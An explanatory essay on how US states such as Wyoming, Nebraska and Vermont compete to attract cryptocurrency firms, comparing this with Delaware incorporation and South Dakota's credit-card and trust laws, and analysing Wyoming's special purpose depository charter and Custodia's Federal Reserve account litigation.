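# Crypto-friendly states and what they show about competition for new technology

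## What can a state offer a new industry?

Since 2018 several US states have passed laws meant to attract cryptocurrency firms. Wyoming went furthest, with a new kind of bank, two legal forms for online organizations and its own definitions of digital property. Vermont, Nebraska, Tennessee and Alabama passed narrower laws. New York had adopted a strict licensing rule in 2015. In what scholars call jurisdictional competition, states try to attract firms, assets or tax revenue by offering better laws, lighter rules or lower taxes than other states. States now try to attract AI developers and data centers as well, and the crypto laws are a recent example that has run long enough to have results.

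How much a state can offer depends heavily on who else must honor the offer. A crypto firm usually sells to customers in many states and needs to move dollars, and both activities take it beyond the authority of the state that invited it.

### The technology, and why its firms went looking for a state

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, so no single company holds the master copy. *Vermont Continues Its Blockchain Play*, a note by the law firm Blank Rome, stresses that nobody can easily alter an entry once the network has confirmed it. Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin are units on such a ledger, and whoever holds a unit's secret key can spend it.

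A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer ties its value to another asset, usually the US dollar. Issuers typically hold dollars or short-term government debt so that they can buy the coins back at face value. They therefore need somewhere safe to keep these reserves.

Crypto custodians hold digital assets for other people, in practice by guarding the keys. If a custodian loses the keys, or mixes customers' coins with its own and then fails, its customers may have to seek repayment alongside its other creditors.

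A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that governs shared funds or software through token votes and code on a blockchain. Its members may not know one another's names. If a DAO has no legal form, a court may treat its members as partners, each personally liable for what the group owes.

Around 2018, crypto firms had trouble getting bank accounts. Federal law makes banks watch their customers for money laundering, and many banks decided that clients who dealt in pseudonymous money were not worth the risk. The law was also unsettled. The Treasury's financial crimes unit had treated crypto exchanges as money transmitters since 2013, the tax authority had treated the coins as property since 2014, and the commodities regulator had called bitcoin a commodity in 2015. In 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that the tokens of one DAO were securities. State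 commercial codes, meanwhile, had no clear rule on who owned a token after a sale or a loan. State legislators could amend the codes, but the banking problem was harder to fix, and it came back. The Congressional Research Service's *Banking and Cryptocurrency* (2025) links a later change in regulators' approach to the failure of the exchange FTX and the 2023 closures of Signature and Silvergate, two banks with crypto clients.

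### Who regulates what

Under the dual banking system, a bank can take its charter from a state or from the federal government, and the choice determines whether its main supervisor is the state's banking agency or the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Sykes (2019), in *Federal Preemption in the Dual Banking System*, explains that Congress never planned this. It created national charters in 1863 and 1864, expecting state banks to convert, and in 1865 put a ten percent tax on their banknotes to encourage them to do so. State banks switched to paper checks, which escaped the tax, and state agencies later attracted banks by offering laxer rules. State-chartered banks have outnumbered national ones since 1895. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Most community banks are state-chartered and the share is increasing*, finds that small banks also favor state charters.

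State-chartered banks usually have a federal supervisor too. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises those that are its members, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises insured state banks that are not members. A state bank with neither membership nor insurance can have its home state as its only banking supervisor, and Wyoming's crypto banks began this way.

Federal law can also displace state law, a power known as preemption. This benefits national banks, Sykes notes, because the Supreme Court has held that states may not "significantly interfere" with their powers. State banks have no such general protection when they operate in other states. Congress can protect them for a particular purpose, as it did in 1980 when it let federally insured state banks charge out-of-state borrowers the interest rates allowed in the banks' home states.

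The states are the main regulators of payments outside banks. A firm that moves money for customers is a money transmitter, and according to Cooley's *US States Adopt Model Money Transmission Act, but Harmonization Remains Elusive* (2024), every state except Montana had its own licensing regime. A payments firm that wants to operate nationwide therefore needs dozens of licenses. It must also meet federal anti-money-laundering requirements (Cooley 2023). State supervisors wrote a model law to reduce the licensing burden. More than half the states have enacted at least part of it, according to the *Money Transmission Modernization Act (MTMA)* page kept by the supervisors' association, the CSBS, though examiners apply it unevenly. Some states have also extended licensing to crypto, including Alaska in June 2026, according to Orrick's *Alaska overhauls money transmission licensing, imposes new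 virtual currency kiosk requirements* (2026).

Both federal and state laws govern securities, and a state can relax only its own. When Wyoming exempted some tokens from its securities law in 2018, sellers of those tokens still had to meet the SEC's requirements. States have the most freedom in company law, because nearly every American corporation and limited liability company (LLC) is formed under a state statute.

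A state can create a bank but cannot by itself connect it to the federal payment system. Banks settle payments directly with the Federal Reserve through a master account at one of its twelve regional Reserve Banks. A bank without a master account has to pay a bank that has one to act for it, or use a private network. The Tenth Circuit confirmed this for one Wyoming crypto bank in *Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2025). Everyone in the case agreed that Custodia was eligible for an account, which requires only a state or federal charter and a business of taking deposits. But the Kansas City Reserve Bank refused its application because it judged a crypto-focused bank too risky.

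The dispute concerned two statutes. A 1980 law provides that Federal Reserve services "shall be available" to banks that are not members, and Custodia read this as a right to an account. The judges read the phrase as part of a list of pricing rules. They gave more weight to the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, under which a Reserve Bank "may" receive a bank's deposits and can therefore decline them.

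The opposing view has support among judges. Three voted to rehear the case when the court denied rehearing in March 2026, and Judge Tymkovich's dissent questioned whether Congress had given Reserve Banks "unfettered discretion" over state-chartered banks (*Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors*, 2026). The ruling stands because the Supreme Court declined the case on November 16, 2026, as the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. The limited payment account that the Federal Reserve Board (2026) proposed in May would not entitle state-chartered banks to access either, because it would leave legal eligibility unchanged and Reserve Banks would still decide each request.

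### Four kinds of offer

A license or charter is permission to run a business that the law otherwise prohibits. The main crypto example is Wyoming's special purpose depository institution (SPDI), a bank that may keep digital assets for customers but may not lend out their deposits. One state's permission often isn't enough elsewhere. When New York's BitLicense rule came out, the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained that it covers virtual currency business involving New York or a New York resident, so being located in another state does not exempt a firm. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* lists the usual ways to comply as a BitLicense or an approved New York banking charter, and a Wyoming charter is neither. Federal agencies don't have to defer to a Wyoming charter either, as Custodia found.

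A state charter can still be worth having if the private companies a firm needs to work with accept it. In 2012, Georgia created a limited purpose bank charter for card-payment processors that wanted direct access to Visa and Mastercard. Few firms used it before 2025. That year, according to *Innovative Charters and Skinny Master Accounts*, a 2026 outline for lawyers, Fiserv processed the first payments under the charter and Stripe obtained one too.

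A company form gives a group a legal existence and usually protects its members from its debts. Wyoming's DAO LLC, a limited liability company registered as a decentralized autonomous organization, is one crypto example. Of the four things a state can offer, company forms keep their effect best in other states, because courts across the country generally apply the chartering state's law to relations among a company's owners and managers. A customer who sues the company, however, can often rely on the law of another state.

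Other states are less certain to recognize a new legal form than an old one. New York's LLC statute, in the section on *Transactions of business outside the state*, declares the legislature's intention that other states recognize New York LLCs under the Constitution's full faith and credit clause, which requires states to respect one another's laws and judgments. The legislature would not have needed to say this if recognition were certain. When only some states had LLC statutes, it was unclear whether members' protection would hold in a state without one, and the same question arises for DAOs because few states have enacted a DAO form. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* forbids the secretary of state to register a DAO from elsewhere. Federal agencies generally accept that a state-created company exists, but they decide for themselves how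 to tax it and whether its tokens are securities.

Property law settles what a thing is and who owns it. Wyoming's code sorts digital assets into digital consumer assets, digital securities and virtual currency, which helps a court decide, for example, whether a buyer or a lender has the better claim to a token. Other states do not have to adopt these categories, though Alabama's 2026 law uses the same three. Whether an out-of-state judge applies Wyoming's rule depends on where the parties are and what their contract provides. Federal bankruptcy courts generally follow state law in defining property rights, so such a rule can matter in federal court even though it does not bind the SEC.

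The last kind of offer is money and cheap power. In 2021, Kentucky exempted the electricity used by commercial cryptocurrency miners from its sales tax. These firms run computers that add entries to a blockchain, and they earn coins for doing so. The tax break doesn't depend on any other state or a federal agency honoring it, because the firm gets the whole benefit where it uses the electricity, but any other state can match it.

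### The main state laws

- 2015, New York. The Department of Financial Services published the final BitLicense regulation on June 3, and it took effect on June 24.
- 2018, Vermont. The governor signed S.269 on May 30, as the state's page for the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to blockchain business development* (2018) records. It lets an LLC that uses blockchain technology for a material part of its business elect to become a "blockchain-based" LLC.
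- 2018 to 2024, Wyoming. The legislature passed a first group of blockchain laws in the session that ended in March 2018. It added the SPDI charter in 2019, the DAO LLC in 2021 and, in 2024, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA), a form for DAOs with at least 100 members.
- 2021, Nebraska. The Nebraska Financial Innovation Act created a charter for digital asset depository institutions, which may hold crypto for customers and issue stablecoins.
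- 2022, Tennessee. The state allowed LLCs to register as decentralized organizations.
- 2026, Alabama. The governor signed a DUNA law at the start of April, and the text of the Alabama Legislature's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Law* (2026) sets October 1 as its effective date.

All of these laws except New York's were meant to attract business. Vermont's sponsor, Senator Alison Clarkson, told VTDigger (2018), a local news site, that the state's captive insurance industry had helped inspire the bill. A captive is an insurer that a company sets up to cover its own risks, and Vermont had spent years writing laws to attract captives.

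### What would count as success

Legislators tend to cite registrations because those numbers are available quickly. Tyler Lindholm, a sponsor of Wyoming's first laws, said in 2018 that two or three crypto-related companies were registering in the state every day, as the legal technology association ILTA (2018) reported. But registering is easy. Even a Wyoming DAO LLC needs only filed articles and a registered agent in the state, and the person who forms it need not be a member. A better measure is the number of firms that have customers and do what the law was written to allow. Success by that measure can take years. Nebraska passed its charter law in 2021, and Telcoin obtained a charter under it in November 2025.

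Most legislators promise jobs and tax revenue. A fair estimate includes only what the state would not have had otherwise, minus the taxes it gave up and the cost of supervising the new firms. This is hard to measure because a company can hold a Wyoming charter and keep its staff elsewhere.

The rules also have to protect customers. How well they do so shows mainly when a firm fails, in how much of their assets customers get back and how soon. Many of those customers live in other states and had no vote on the rules, so a state can collect the fees from a weak law while outsiders bear much of the loss.

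Finally, a law has to last, even though other states can copy it and Congress can pass its own. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 set up a federal framework for stablecoins. Shipkevich PLLC's *Stablecoins, Crypto Kiosks, and the States* explains that this framework operates alongside state money transmission law. A state charter has lasted if firms still choose it when a federal alternative is available.

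## When has a state gained by going first?

States competed for business long before crypto. Delaware raised much of its public revenue from company charters, South Dakota drew the credit card industry by abolishing its limit on interest rates, and several states attracted family fortunes by letting trusts last forever. Going first helped South Dakota, but only because a Supreme Court ruling had just made its law valuable to banks. Delaware was not the first state to compete for charters. How much a state gained also depended on whether it could collect revenue from the firms that came.

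### Why competition might work, or not

Economists usually start with Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). He asked how a government can learn what people want of services like policing, which it can't sell to them individually. People who expect their answers to set their tax bills have reason to understate what they want. Tiebout argued that they reveal it by moving. A family that cares about schools picks a suburb that spends heavily on them and accepts the taxes. With enough towns to choose from, the result comes close to what a market would produce.

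Tiebout made the strong assumptions that people move freely, know what every town offers and live on dividends, so that no job ties them down. He also assumed that no town's services help or harm its neighbors, though he knew this is often false. A town benefits when the next one sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffers when the next one neglects its policing. He thought the argument applied less strongly to states than to towns.

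A company can change its legal home much more easily than a family can move. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and so choose the law that governs its directors and shareholders. But managers have a large say in the choice, and shareholders bear the consequences. In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that states had therefore joined in a "race for the bottom" in protecting shareholders from managers. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that state law gives shareholders what they want, so competition among states produces a race to the top, as Ahdieh (2012) recounts. Winter reasoned that the threat of takeover restrains managers, because if they choose a law that lets them exploit shareholders, the share price falls and someone can buy the company cheaply and replace them.

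Cary and Winter disagreed about where the race between states was heading, but both assumed there was one. Kahan and Kamar doubted that in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002). By 1989, Winter had already conceded that the race was more of "a leisurely walk".

### Delaware and its missing rivals

To see what a state would earn by attracting incorporations, Kahan and Kamar calculated the annual tax each state would charge a hypothetical public company with $600 million in assets that incorporated there but did no business there. Delaware would collect $150,000, followed by Georgia with $5,000. Nevada would collect $85, South Dakota $10 and Wyoming nothing. Nevada was supposedly Delaware's leading competitor, and about 200 public companies based elsewhere had incorporated there. Kahan and Kamar estimated that Nevada gained about $26,200 a year from them, including one-time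 fees. A state trying to profit from charters would be unlikely to charge so little.

The other possible gain is work for local lawyers. Kahan and Kamar estimated that Delaware's position brought its lawyers an extra $227 million in revenue in 2001. That is a lot for a small state, but about what one large law firm outside New York took in. A single car plant can bring several thousand jobs, which helps explain why governors focus their efforts and tax breaks on factories.

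In recent years, taxes and fees on companies formed in Delaware have supplied more than a quarter of the state's general fund, but Delaware did not gain this income by going first. New Jersey was the leading home for large companies until 1913, when its legislature tightened its company law and firms began to leave for Delaware. Since then, Delaware has had a specialized court, lawyers who know its company law and an obvious need to keep companies there. The law professor Roberta Romano has argued that this need reassures companies, because a state that depends on charter revenue is unlikely to act against the firms that pay it.

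A rival would have to build all of that before it earned anything, and its voters would see little of the benefit. Kahan and Kamar think these barriers and politics explain why so few states have tried. Their argument was stronger in 2002 than it is now, since Texas opened a business court in 2024 and Tesla moved its incorporation there the same year. But Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that Delaware's main competitive pressure comes from the federal government, which takes over big enough issues in company law or threatens to.

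### South Dakota's credit cards

Banks have had less freedom than other companies to choose which state regulates them. Butler and Macey pointed out in *The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System* (1988) that a bank could choose only between a national charter and one from the state where it did business. It also needed federal deposit insurance to compete for customers, and the insurance came with federal rules. They therefore saw little real competition between regulators. Later research has found state examiners more lenient than federal ones, which suggests that the choice of charter matters.

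They did not want more competition under the rules of the time either. The insurance fund charged all banks the same premium rate, however risky they were, so a state that let its banks take big risks could pass most of the losses on to banks in other states. Butler and Macey thought competition would become useful if premiums reflected risk and banks could open branches across state lines. Congress passed laws providing for both, in 1991 and 1994, so states now have more room to compete than Butler and Macey described.

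Credit cards were the exception they noted, and the Supreme Court had made it possible. In *Marquette* (1978), a Nebraska bank was lending to cardholders in Minnesota at a rate above Minnesota's legal limit. The Court held that a national bank may charge customers in any state the rate its home state allows. So if one state dropped its limit, a national bank based there could ignore the limits of all the others.

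The timing made South Dakota's move valuable. *Trust the Process*, Kraning's history of the state's financial industry, describes how interest rates had climbed to about 20 percent while state limits were mostly between 10 and 15. Citibank was paying more to borrow money than it could charge its cardholders, and its card business was losing almost $300,000 a day. South Dakota was already moving to abolish its limit, but Citibank also needed an invitation, because federal law barred a bank group from acquiring a bank in another state unless that state agreed. South Dakota was one of only two states whose legislature was in session. Citibank's chief executive promised 400 jobs, and the legislature removed the limit and let out-of-state banks in. Citibank moved its card business there in 1981, which eventually brought 3,000 jobs.

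Delaware passed an almost identical law in 1981, a year after South Dakota, and its governor promised to make the state "the Luxembourg of the United States". South Dakota still kept its industry, and Wells Fargo and other large banks also set up there. Almost 15,000 people in Sioux Falls now work in finance, 8.9 percent of the city's jobs compared with 5.5 percent nationally. Kraning also reports $3.5 trillion in bank assets in the state, but that figure is a poor measure of local activity because Citibank and Wells Fargo are legally headquartered there and lend nationwide.

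Kraning's account is a narrative with no comparison state, so it is hard to say how much of this growth South Dakota would have had anyway. Still, a single employer that arrives with thousands of jobs right after a change in the law is about as clear a case as this field offers. The cost fell mostly on cardholders in other states, who had no vote in South Dakota and paid rates that their own legislatures had prohibited. But many of them might otherwise have had no card at all, since a bank that borrows at 20 percent won't lend for long at 12.

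### Trusts that never end

In a trust, a trustee holds assets for the benefit of others. English and American law long limited how far into the future a trust could reach. Under the Rule Against Perpetuities, an interest in a trust had to become certain within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983. According to Kraning, the aim was apparently to help a gold-mining company rather than to attract trusts. Trusts did not come, and for the next few years the average trust account in South Dakota was only slightly larger than in North Dakota or Iowa.

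In 1986, Congress made the repeal more valuable by taxing gifts that skip a generation, such as a grandparent's gift to a grandchild, but exempting a fixed sum for each donor. If donors put that sum into a trust, it can grow and support their descendants without further estate tax for as long as the trust lasts. A state without the rule could therefore offer a tax exemption that never expired, at the federal government's expense.

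Private trusts file no public records, so Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005), measured the response using the annual reports that banks and other supervised trustees send to four federal agencies. These reports show trust assets by state. Using a method called differences-in-differences, they compared how assets changed in states that abolished the rule with how they changed over the same years in states that kept it, controlling for other changes in state law and for economic conditions.

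Through 2003, abolishing the rule raised a state's reported trust assets by an average of about $6 billion, or 20 percent, and its average account size by about $200,000. Seventeen states abolished the rule in that period, which implies that roughly $100 billion moved, a tenth of all reported trust assets. The $100 billion figure is a point estimate and leaves out trustees that don't report to federal bank regulators. One of the researchers later co-wrote a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that calls the figure an understatement of the effect on current practice.

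This comparison could mislead if the states that changed their law were already gaining trust business for other reasons. Two further results make that less likely. Only states that did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere gained business, whereas a general upward trend should have shown up in the others too. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff also found, in *Perpetuities or Taxes* (2006), that abolishing the rule brought no extra trust business in the years before the federal tax.

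The finding about state taxes also means that the winning states collected no income tax on the trust money they attracted. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach conclude that local bankers and lawyers, who earn fees from trusts, push for these laws even when the state treasury gets little. South Dakota fits that account. Financial Advisor's *Moguls Rent South Dakota Addresses to Dodge Taxes Forever* reported that trust companies paid about $1.2 million a year in franchise tax, in a state with a budget of about $4 billion. Locally chartered trust companies employed about 100 people, not counting the trust departments of national banks or the work that went to law firms.

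Trust assets in South Dakota grew from $104 billion in 2011 to $607 billion in 2021. Kraning again attributes part of the growth to federal policy. The United States requires foreign banks to report on accounts that Americans hold, but it has not joined the international system under which more than 100 countries report to one another, so foreigners can keep money in American trusts with less disclosure. Citibank, which had set up a trust company in South Dakota in 1995 alongside its card business, also promoted the state's trusts around the country. In 1997 the governor created a task force with the trust industry, and the legislature has regularly amended the state's trust law since. These updates probably did more for South Dakota than its early start in 1983.

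### Three questions to ask of an offer

Butler and Macey list economists' conditions for useful competition among governments. Firms must be able to move cheaply, governments must be free to choose their laws, a law's effects must stay inside the place that passed it, and lawmakers must respond when a law works badly. Together with the precedents, these conditions suggest three questions about any state's offer.

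A state gains more from going first when other states must honor its law. South Dakota's interest rate law was worth a great deal because *Marquette* bound every other state. Asset protection trusts had no such certainty. In 1997, Alaska began letting people put their own money into a trust for their own benefit and keep it from their creditors. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach give the example of a surgeon who does this and later injures a patient, who wins in court but still can't reach the money. By 2005 at least seven states had such laws, but nobody knew whether courts elsewhere would respect them, and Sitkoff and Schanzenbach found no clear effect on trust assets. Even doubtful protection has some value to the person who holds it, though, because a creditor who faces a long fight over a trust may settle for less.

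A state's gain from going first depends partly on whether firms can accept its offer without moving staff or facilities. If they can, more firms will accept, but the state gains little unless it charges them. Delaware charges firms, while Nevada charged them very little. Citibank, by contrast, had to run its card business from South Dakota, and the state gained mainly from the jobs that came with it.

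A state's lawmakers have less reason to fix a bad rule when it hurts only outsiders. It also matters whether those outsiders can protect themselves. Investors can pay less for shares in a company whose home state treats shareholders badly, which is the core of Winter's reply to Cary. A borrower can turn down an expensive card, but the surgeon's patient never agreed to anything and has no such protection.

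| Offer | Must others honor it? | Usable without moving? | Who bears the cost of a bad rule? | What the state gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware incorporation | Yes, between owners and managers | Yes | Shareholders, mostly elsewhere | Large, steady tax revenue |
| South Dakota card lending | Yes, for national banks | No, the card business had to move | Borrowers, mostly elsewhere | Thousands of jobs |
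| Perpetual trusts | Generally | Yes, with a local trustee | Mainly the federal Treasury | Trust assets and fees, little tax |
| Asset protection trusts | Doubtful | Yes, with a local trustee | Creditors anywhere | No clear gain by 2003 |

The questions do not explain South Dakota's 1983 repeal well. A donor from another state could use it by naming a local trustee, courts elsewhere would generally have respected the choice, and almost none of the cost would have fallen on South Dakotans. Those answers suggest that the money should have come at once, but it didn't come for years. The questions can show what would hold an offer back, but not whether anyone wants it. Congress created the demand three years later with a tax law that the state's legislators could not have planned for.

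## Did Wyoming's crypto bank charter work?

When Wyoming created its special purpose depository institution (SPDI) charter in 2019, there was already demand for it because crypto firms struggled to get ordinary bank accounts. South Dakota's trust law, by contrast, took years to attract customers. But Wyoming could not give its new banks accounts at the Federal Reserve. Five firms have held the charter since 2020, and three had opened by early 2026. Only Kraken, a large crypto exchange, has obtained a Federal Reserve account for its SPDI. Kraken got the account five and a half years after its charter, with tight limits and an initial term of one year.

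### A bank that may not lend

According to the opening findings of the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 47, House of Representatives* (2019), which created the SPDI, banks were refusing even the dollars that crypto firms had earned by selling cryptocurrency. The legislators wanted a bank that would specialize in the federally required customer checks that had deterred other banks.

An SPDI may take deposits, make payments for its depositors and buy safe debt such as Treasury securities. It may not make loans, including by covering a customer's overdraft. At all times it must hold unpledged liquid assets worth at least 100 percent of its deposits. These can include cash in its own vault, dollars held at a Reserve Bank or a federally insured bank, and highly liquid investments such as Treasuries.

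Wyoming requires its other state banks to carry federal deposit insurance. Insurance is optional for an SPDI because a bank that holds a dollar of safe assets for every dollar deposited should be able to repay everyone. An SPDI without insurance must disclose this on its website, at its counters and in its advertising, and each depositor must sign a statement acknowledging it. The 2019 law let SPDIs serve only businesses, which had to keep at least $5,000 on deposit. *Special purpose depository institution-amendments* (2025), a bill introduced in the Wyoming Legislature that January, proposed opening SPDIs to individuals as well.

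The regulator expected most SPDIs to earn their revenue mainly from custody. According to the Wyoming Division of Banking's *Special Purpose Depository Institutions*, they may hold digital assets for customers, carry out the transactions customers order and manage assets as a fiduciary. The reserve rule covers only dollar deposits. Coins in custody belong to the customers, and an SPDI with $100 million in deposits might hold coins worth many times that.

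To see what full reserves change, suppose a hypothetical SPDI and ordinary bank each hold $100 million of deposits. The SPDI's owners have put in the minimum that the 2019 law required, which was $5 million in capital stock plus a fund equal to three years of operating expenses. At $4 million a year, that fund is $12 million.

| | SPDI | Ordinary bank |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and balances at other banks | $20 million | $10 million |
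| Treasury securities | $90 million | $20 million |
| Loans | None | $78 million |
| Buildings, software and other assets | $7 million | $3 million |
| Total assets | $117 million | $111 million |
| Deposits | $100 million | $100 million |
| Owners' funds | $17 million | $11 million |

If depositors withdraw $40 million in a day, the SPDI pays them by using its cash and selling Treasuries. The ordinary bank can raise only $30 million that way, so it has to borrow the rest or sell loans, probably at a loss. The ordinary bank can also lose money on bad loans, while the SPDI has no loans. If a tenth of the ordinary bank's loans default and it recovers nothing, the bank loses $7.8 million of its owners' $11 million.

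This safety lowers the SPDI's income. If Treasuries yield 4 percent, the SPDI earns $3.6 million a year, which doesn't cover its $4 million in expenses, so it has to charge fees or attract more deposits. If the ordinary bank's loans yield 7 percent, it earns about $6.3 million before paying its depositors interest. In 2021, when short-term Treasuries yielded almost nothing, an SPDI's reserves would have earned almost nothing too.

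Full reserves also do not protect against some of the risks that matter most in crypto. An SPDI can hold a dollar for every dollar deposited and still lose customers' coins to theft or spend its capital on salaries. The 2019 law required insurance or a bond against operational risks, and a cushion for unexpected losses. Starting in its fourth year, an SPDI had to keep a contingency account of at least 2 percent of deposits, or $2 million in the example, and it could ask depositors to contribute.

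Wyoming has since repealed the cushion account, effective July 1, 2026 (Wyoming Legislature, *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate*, 2026). In May 2025 Jeremiah Bishop, the state banking commissioner, had told a legislative committee that the account added complexity without making SPDIs much safer. He said that all four SPDIs considered it a competitive disadvantage, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Summary of Proceedings* (2025). The act also requires a new SPDI to have only one year of operating expenses in hand when it opens, down from three, which lowers the starting funds the example bank needs by $8 million.

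Bishop may be right that the 2 percent contingency account made little difference beside the capital rules. But the legislature relaxed both requirements at once, so an SPDI now needs less money to absorb the losses that full reserves don't cover. A new resolution fund, paid for with part of each SPDI's supervisory fees, replaces the contingency account, but the commissioner may use it only when closing an SPDI, not to keep one from failing.

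The 2019 law requires a special purpose depository institution (SPDI) to keep its main operating headquarters and its chief executive's primary office in Wyoming, though it may serve businesses elsewhere and open branches in other states if their laws allow. Legislators provided $175,604 up to mid-2020 for two additional employees at the state's bank supervisor, and expected fees from the banks to pay for supervision after that.

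### Five charters, three open banks

Kraken Financial received the first charter on September 16, 2020. It was Wyoming's first new bank charter of any kind since 2006, according to Hunton's *The First Cryptocurrency Bank*. Avanti, later renamed Custodia, received the second in October. Banking Exchange's *Wyoming Bank Latest to Receive 'Special Purpose' Charter* reported the third approval, for Wyoming Deposit and Transfer (now BankWyse). Commercium Financial received the fourth, according to its press release (Commercium Financial, 2021).

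An SPDI files a quarterly balance sheet, known as a call report, after it opens. The Wyoming Division of Banking's *Special Purpose Depository Institution Call Reports* is therefore a good guide to which ones have opened and when.

| Firm | Charter approved | Opened | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken Financial | September 16, 2020 | First call report for March 2024 | Open, with a limited Federal Reserve account |
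| Avanti, now Custodia | October 2020 | First call report for December 2022 | Open, without a Federal Reserve account |
| Wyoming Deposit and Transfer, now BankWyse | Mid-2021 | No call report | Not open |
| Commercium Financial | August 9, 2021 | No call report | Not open |
| N3XT | Probably 2025 | December 2025 | Open |

The date of a bank's first report shows only roughly when it opened. Banking Dive reported that N3XT opened in December 2025, but its first report covers March 2026. Its charter date is less certain. The Division of Banking counts only four approvals in its description of the charter, the same number of SPDIs that Bishop mentioned in May 2025. N3XT probably received the fifth charter between then and its opening, and the Division has not updated the count.

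By the end of March 2026, BankWyse and Commercium had held charters for more than four years without filing a report. The state banking board approves a charter after a public hearing, and the new bank then needs a certificate of authority from the commissioner before it may open. Under the 2019 act, a bank lost its charter if it didn't open within six months of receiving the certificate. But the act set no deadline for applying for the certificate, so a firm could keep an unused charter for years.

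Bishop told the committee in May 2025 that the lack of clear requirements for the certificate had led to long delays. He asked for rules that would require proof of paid-in capital, make firms apply for the certificate within three months of approval, and give them twelve months to open, with a possible six-month extension. The 2026 act follows his proposals in part. It lets the commissioner set opening requirements by rule and gives a bank a year to open after it receives the certificate, but it contains no three-month deadline.

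But the legislature eased the capital requirement. An SPDI must now have its capital when it opens instead of when it receives its charter, according to the official summary of the Wyoming Legislature's *Special purpose depository institution-amendments*. An applicant needs only a plan for raising the money. The change should help founders whose investors won't commit until a charter exists. It will also make the number of charters a less reliable measure of how many banks Wyoming has attracted.

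Unclear requirements probably don't fully explain the delays. Robert Slater, a director of Commercium, asked the same committee for a public road map, partly to address investors' concerns. Julie Fellows, the chief executive of BankWyse, wanted legislators to pursue reciprocity with other states and recognition from Congress. Their investors had good reason to hesitate, because Custodia was still in court trying to get the one account that would let an SPDI send dollars without another bank's help.

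### Custodia's application

Custodia applied to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City for a master account in October 2020, the month it received its charter. In January 2021 the Reserve Bank confirmed that Custodia was eligible and told it there were "no showstoppers". Reserve Banks typically decide such requests quickly, but Custodia waited two more years for a decision.

Meanwhile the Federal Reserve Board in Washington wrote guidelines for applicants of this sort. It published them in August 2022. An eligible institution can expect approval if it would not create undue risk for the Federal Reserve, the payment system, financial stability or monetary policy, and would not facilitate illicit activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2026) describes the three tiers that determine how closely a Reserve Bank looks for those risks:

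- Tier 1 consists of federally insured institutions, which get the least scrutiny.
- Tier 2 consists of uninsured institutions that a federal banking agency supervises, or whose holding company the Federal Reserve supervises.
- Tier 3 consists of eligible institutions with neither insurance nor federal bank supervision, which get the most scrutiny.

Optional insurance helped set the SPDI apart from other state banks, but it became a handicap under these guidelines, which put an SPDI without insurance or a federal supervisor in Tier 3. Custodia also applied to join the Federal Reserve System, which would have given it a federal supervisor and, under the guidelines' definitions, moved it to Tier 2. The Federal Reserve rejected both applications in January 2023.

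Custodia had already sued in 2022 over the delay, arguing that federal law gave the agencies one year to decide. After the refusal, it asked the court to order the Reserve Bank to open the account. A court can issue such an order, called mandamus, only when the law requires an official to act and leaves no choice. The case therefore depended on whether a Reserve Bank may refuse an account to an eligible bank.

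In 2024 the federal district court in Wyoming ruled that the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City may deny a master account to Custodia, a crypto bank chartered by the state. The court also dismissed the claim against the Federal Reserve Board because Custodia had not identified a final Board decision that it could challenge. On appeal, the American Bankers Association and other groups filed a brief supporting the Federal Reserve, according to the ABA Banking Journal. A panel of the appeals court upheld the ruling by two votes to one on October 31, 2025.

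Custodia then asked the full Tenth Circuit to rehear the case. Two judges recused themselves and ten took part. The court denied rehearing on March 13, 2026, in an order that names Judges Hartz, Tymkovich and Eid as voting to rehear the case but does not list the votes on the other side. Custodia petitioned the Supreme Court in July. Two crypto trade groups filed briefs, and Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming filed one with former senator Patrick Toomey. The Supreme Court denied review on November 16, 2026, without ruling on who was right. The Tenth Circuit's decision therefore binds federal courts in the six states of its circuit, but courts elsewhere may read the statute differently.

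### Two readings of "shall"

Custodia relied on the Monetary Control Act of 1980, under which the Federal Reserve's priced services "shall be available" to nonmember banks at the prices members pay.

Judge Tymkovich finds two commands there, one about access and one about price. He argues that every eligible bank is entitled to the services and can't use them without a master account, so every eligible bank is entitled to an account. He thinks the background of the act supports him. In 1980 Congress required banks outside the Federal Reserve System to hold reserves set by the Federal Reserve, and in exchange it gave them payment services previously reserved for members.

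The majority read the word "may" in the older Federal Reserve Act as letting Reserve Banks decline deposits. They reasoned that a Reserve Bank that can decline deposits must also be able to decline to open the account that would hold them. Otherwise it would have to open an account for anyone eligible and then check each deposit for risk. They also doubted that Congress would have taken away such an important power in a provision about price lists.

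The majority also relied on a 2022 amendment, sponsored by Senator Toomey, that requires the Federal Reserve to publish a database showing whether it has approved or rejected each request for an account. The judges took the word "rejected" as a sign that Congress knew Reserve Banks could refuse requests. Tymkovich answered that a Reserve Bank can always reject an applicant that isn't eligible. Toomey told the court that his amendment was only about transparency, though courts usually give little weight to what a sponsor says after a law has passed.

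Tymkovich also answered the other points. In 1923 the Supreme Court described the older act's "may" as "words of authorization merely," so he argued that it permits Reserve Banks to take deposits without necessarily leaving them free to refuse. If it did once give them that freedom, he argued, the later act took it away. He also saw a constitutional problem. An official with unreviewable power over who may use the payment system looks like an officer of the United States, whom the president or another authority named in the Constitution must appoint. But boards that include private citizens, some of them elected by private banks, help choose Reserve Bank presidents. The majority held that Custodia had raised this point too late.

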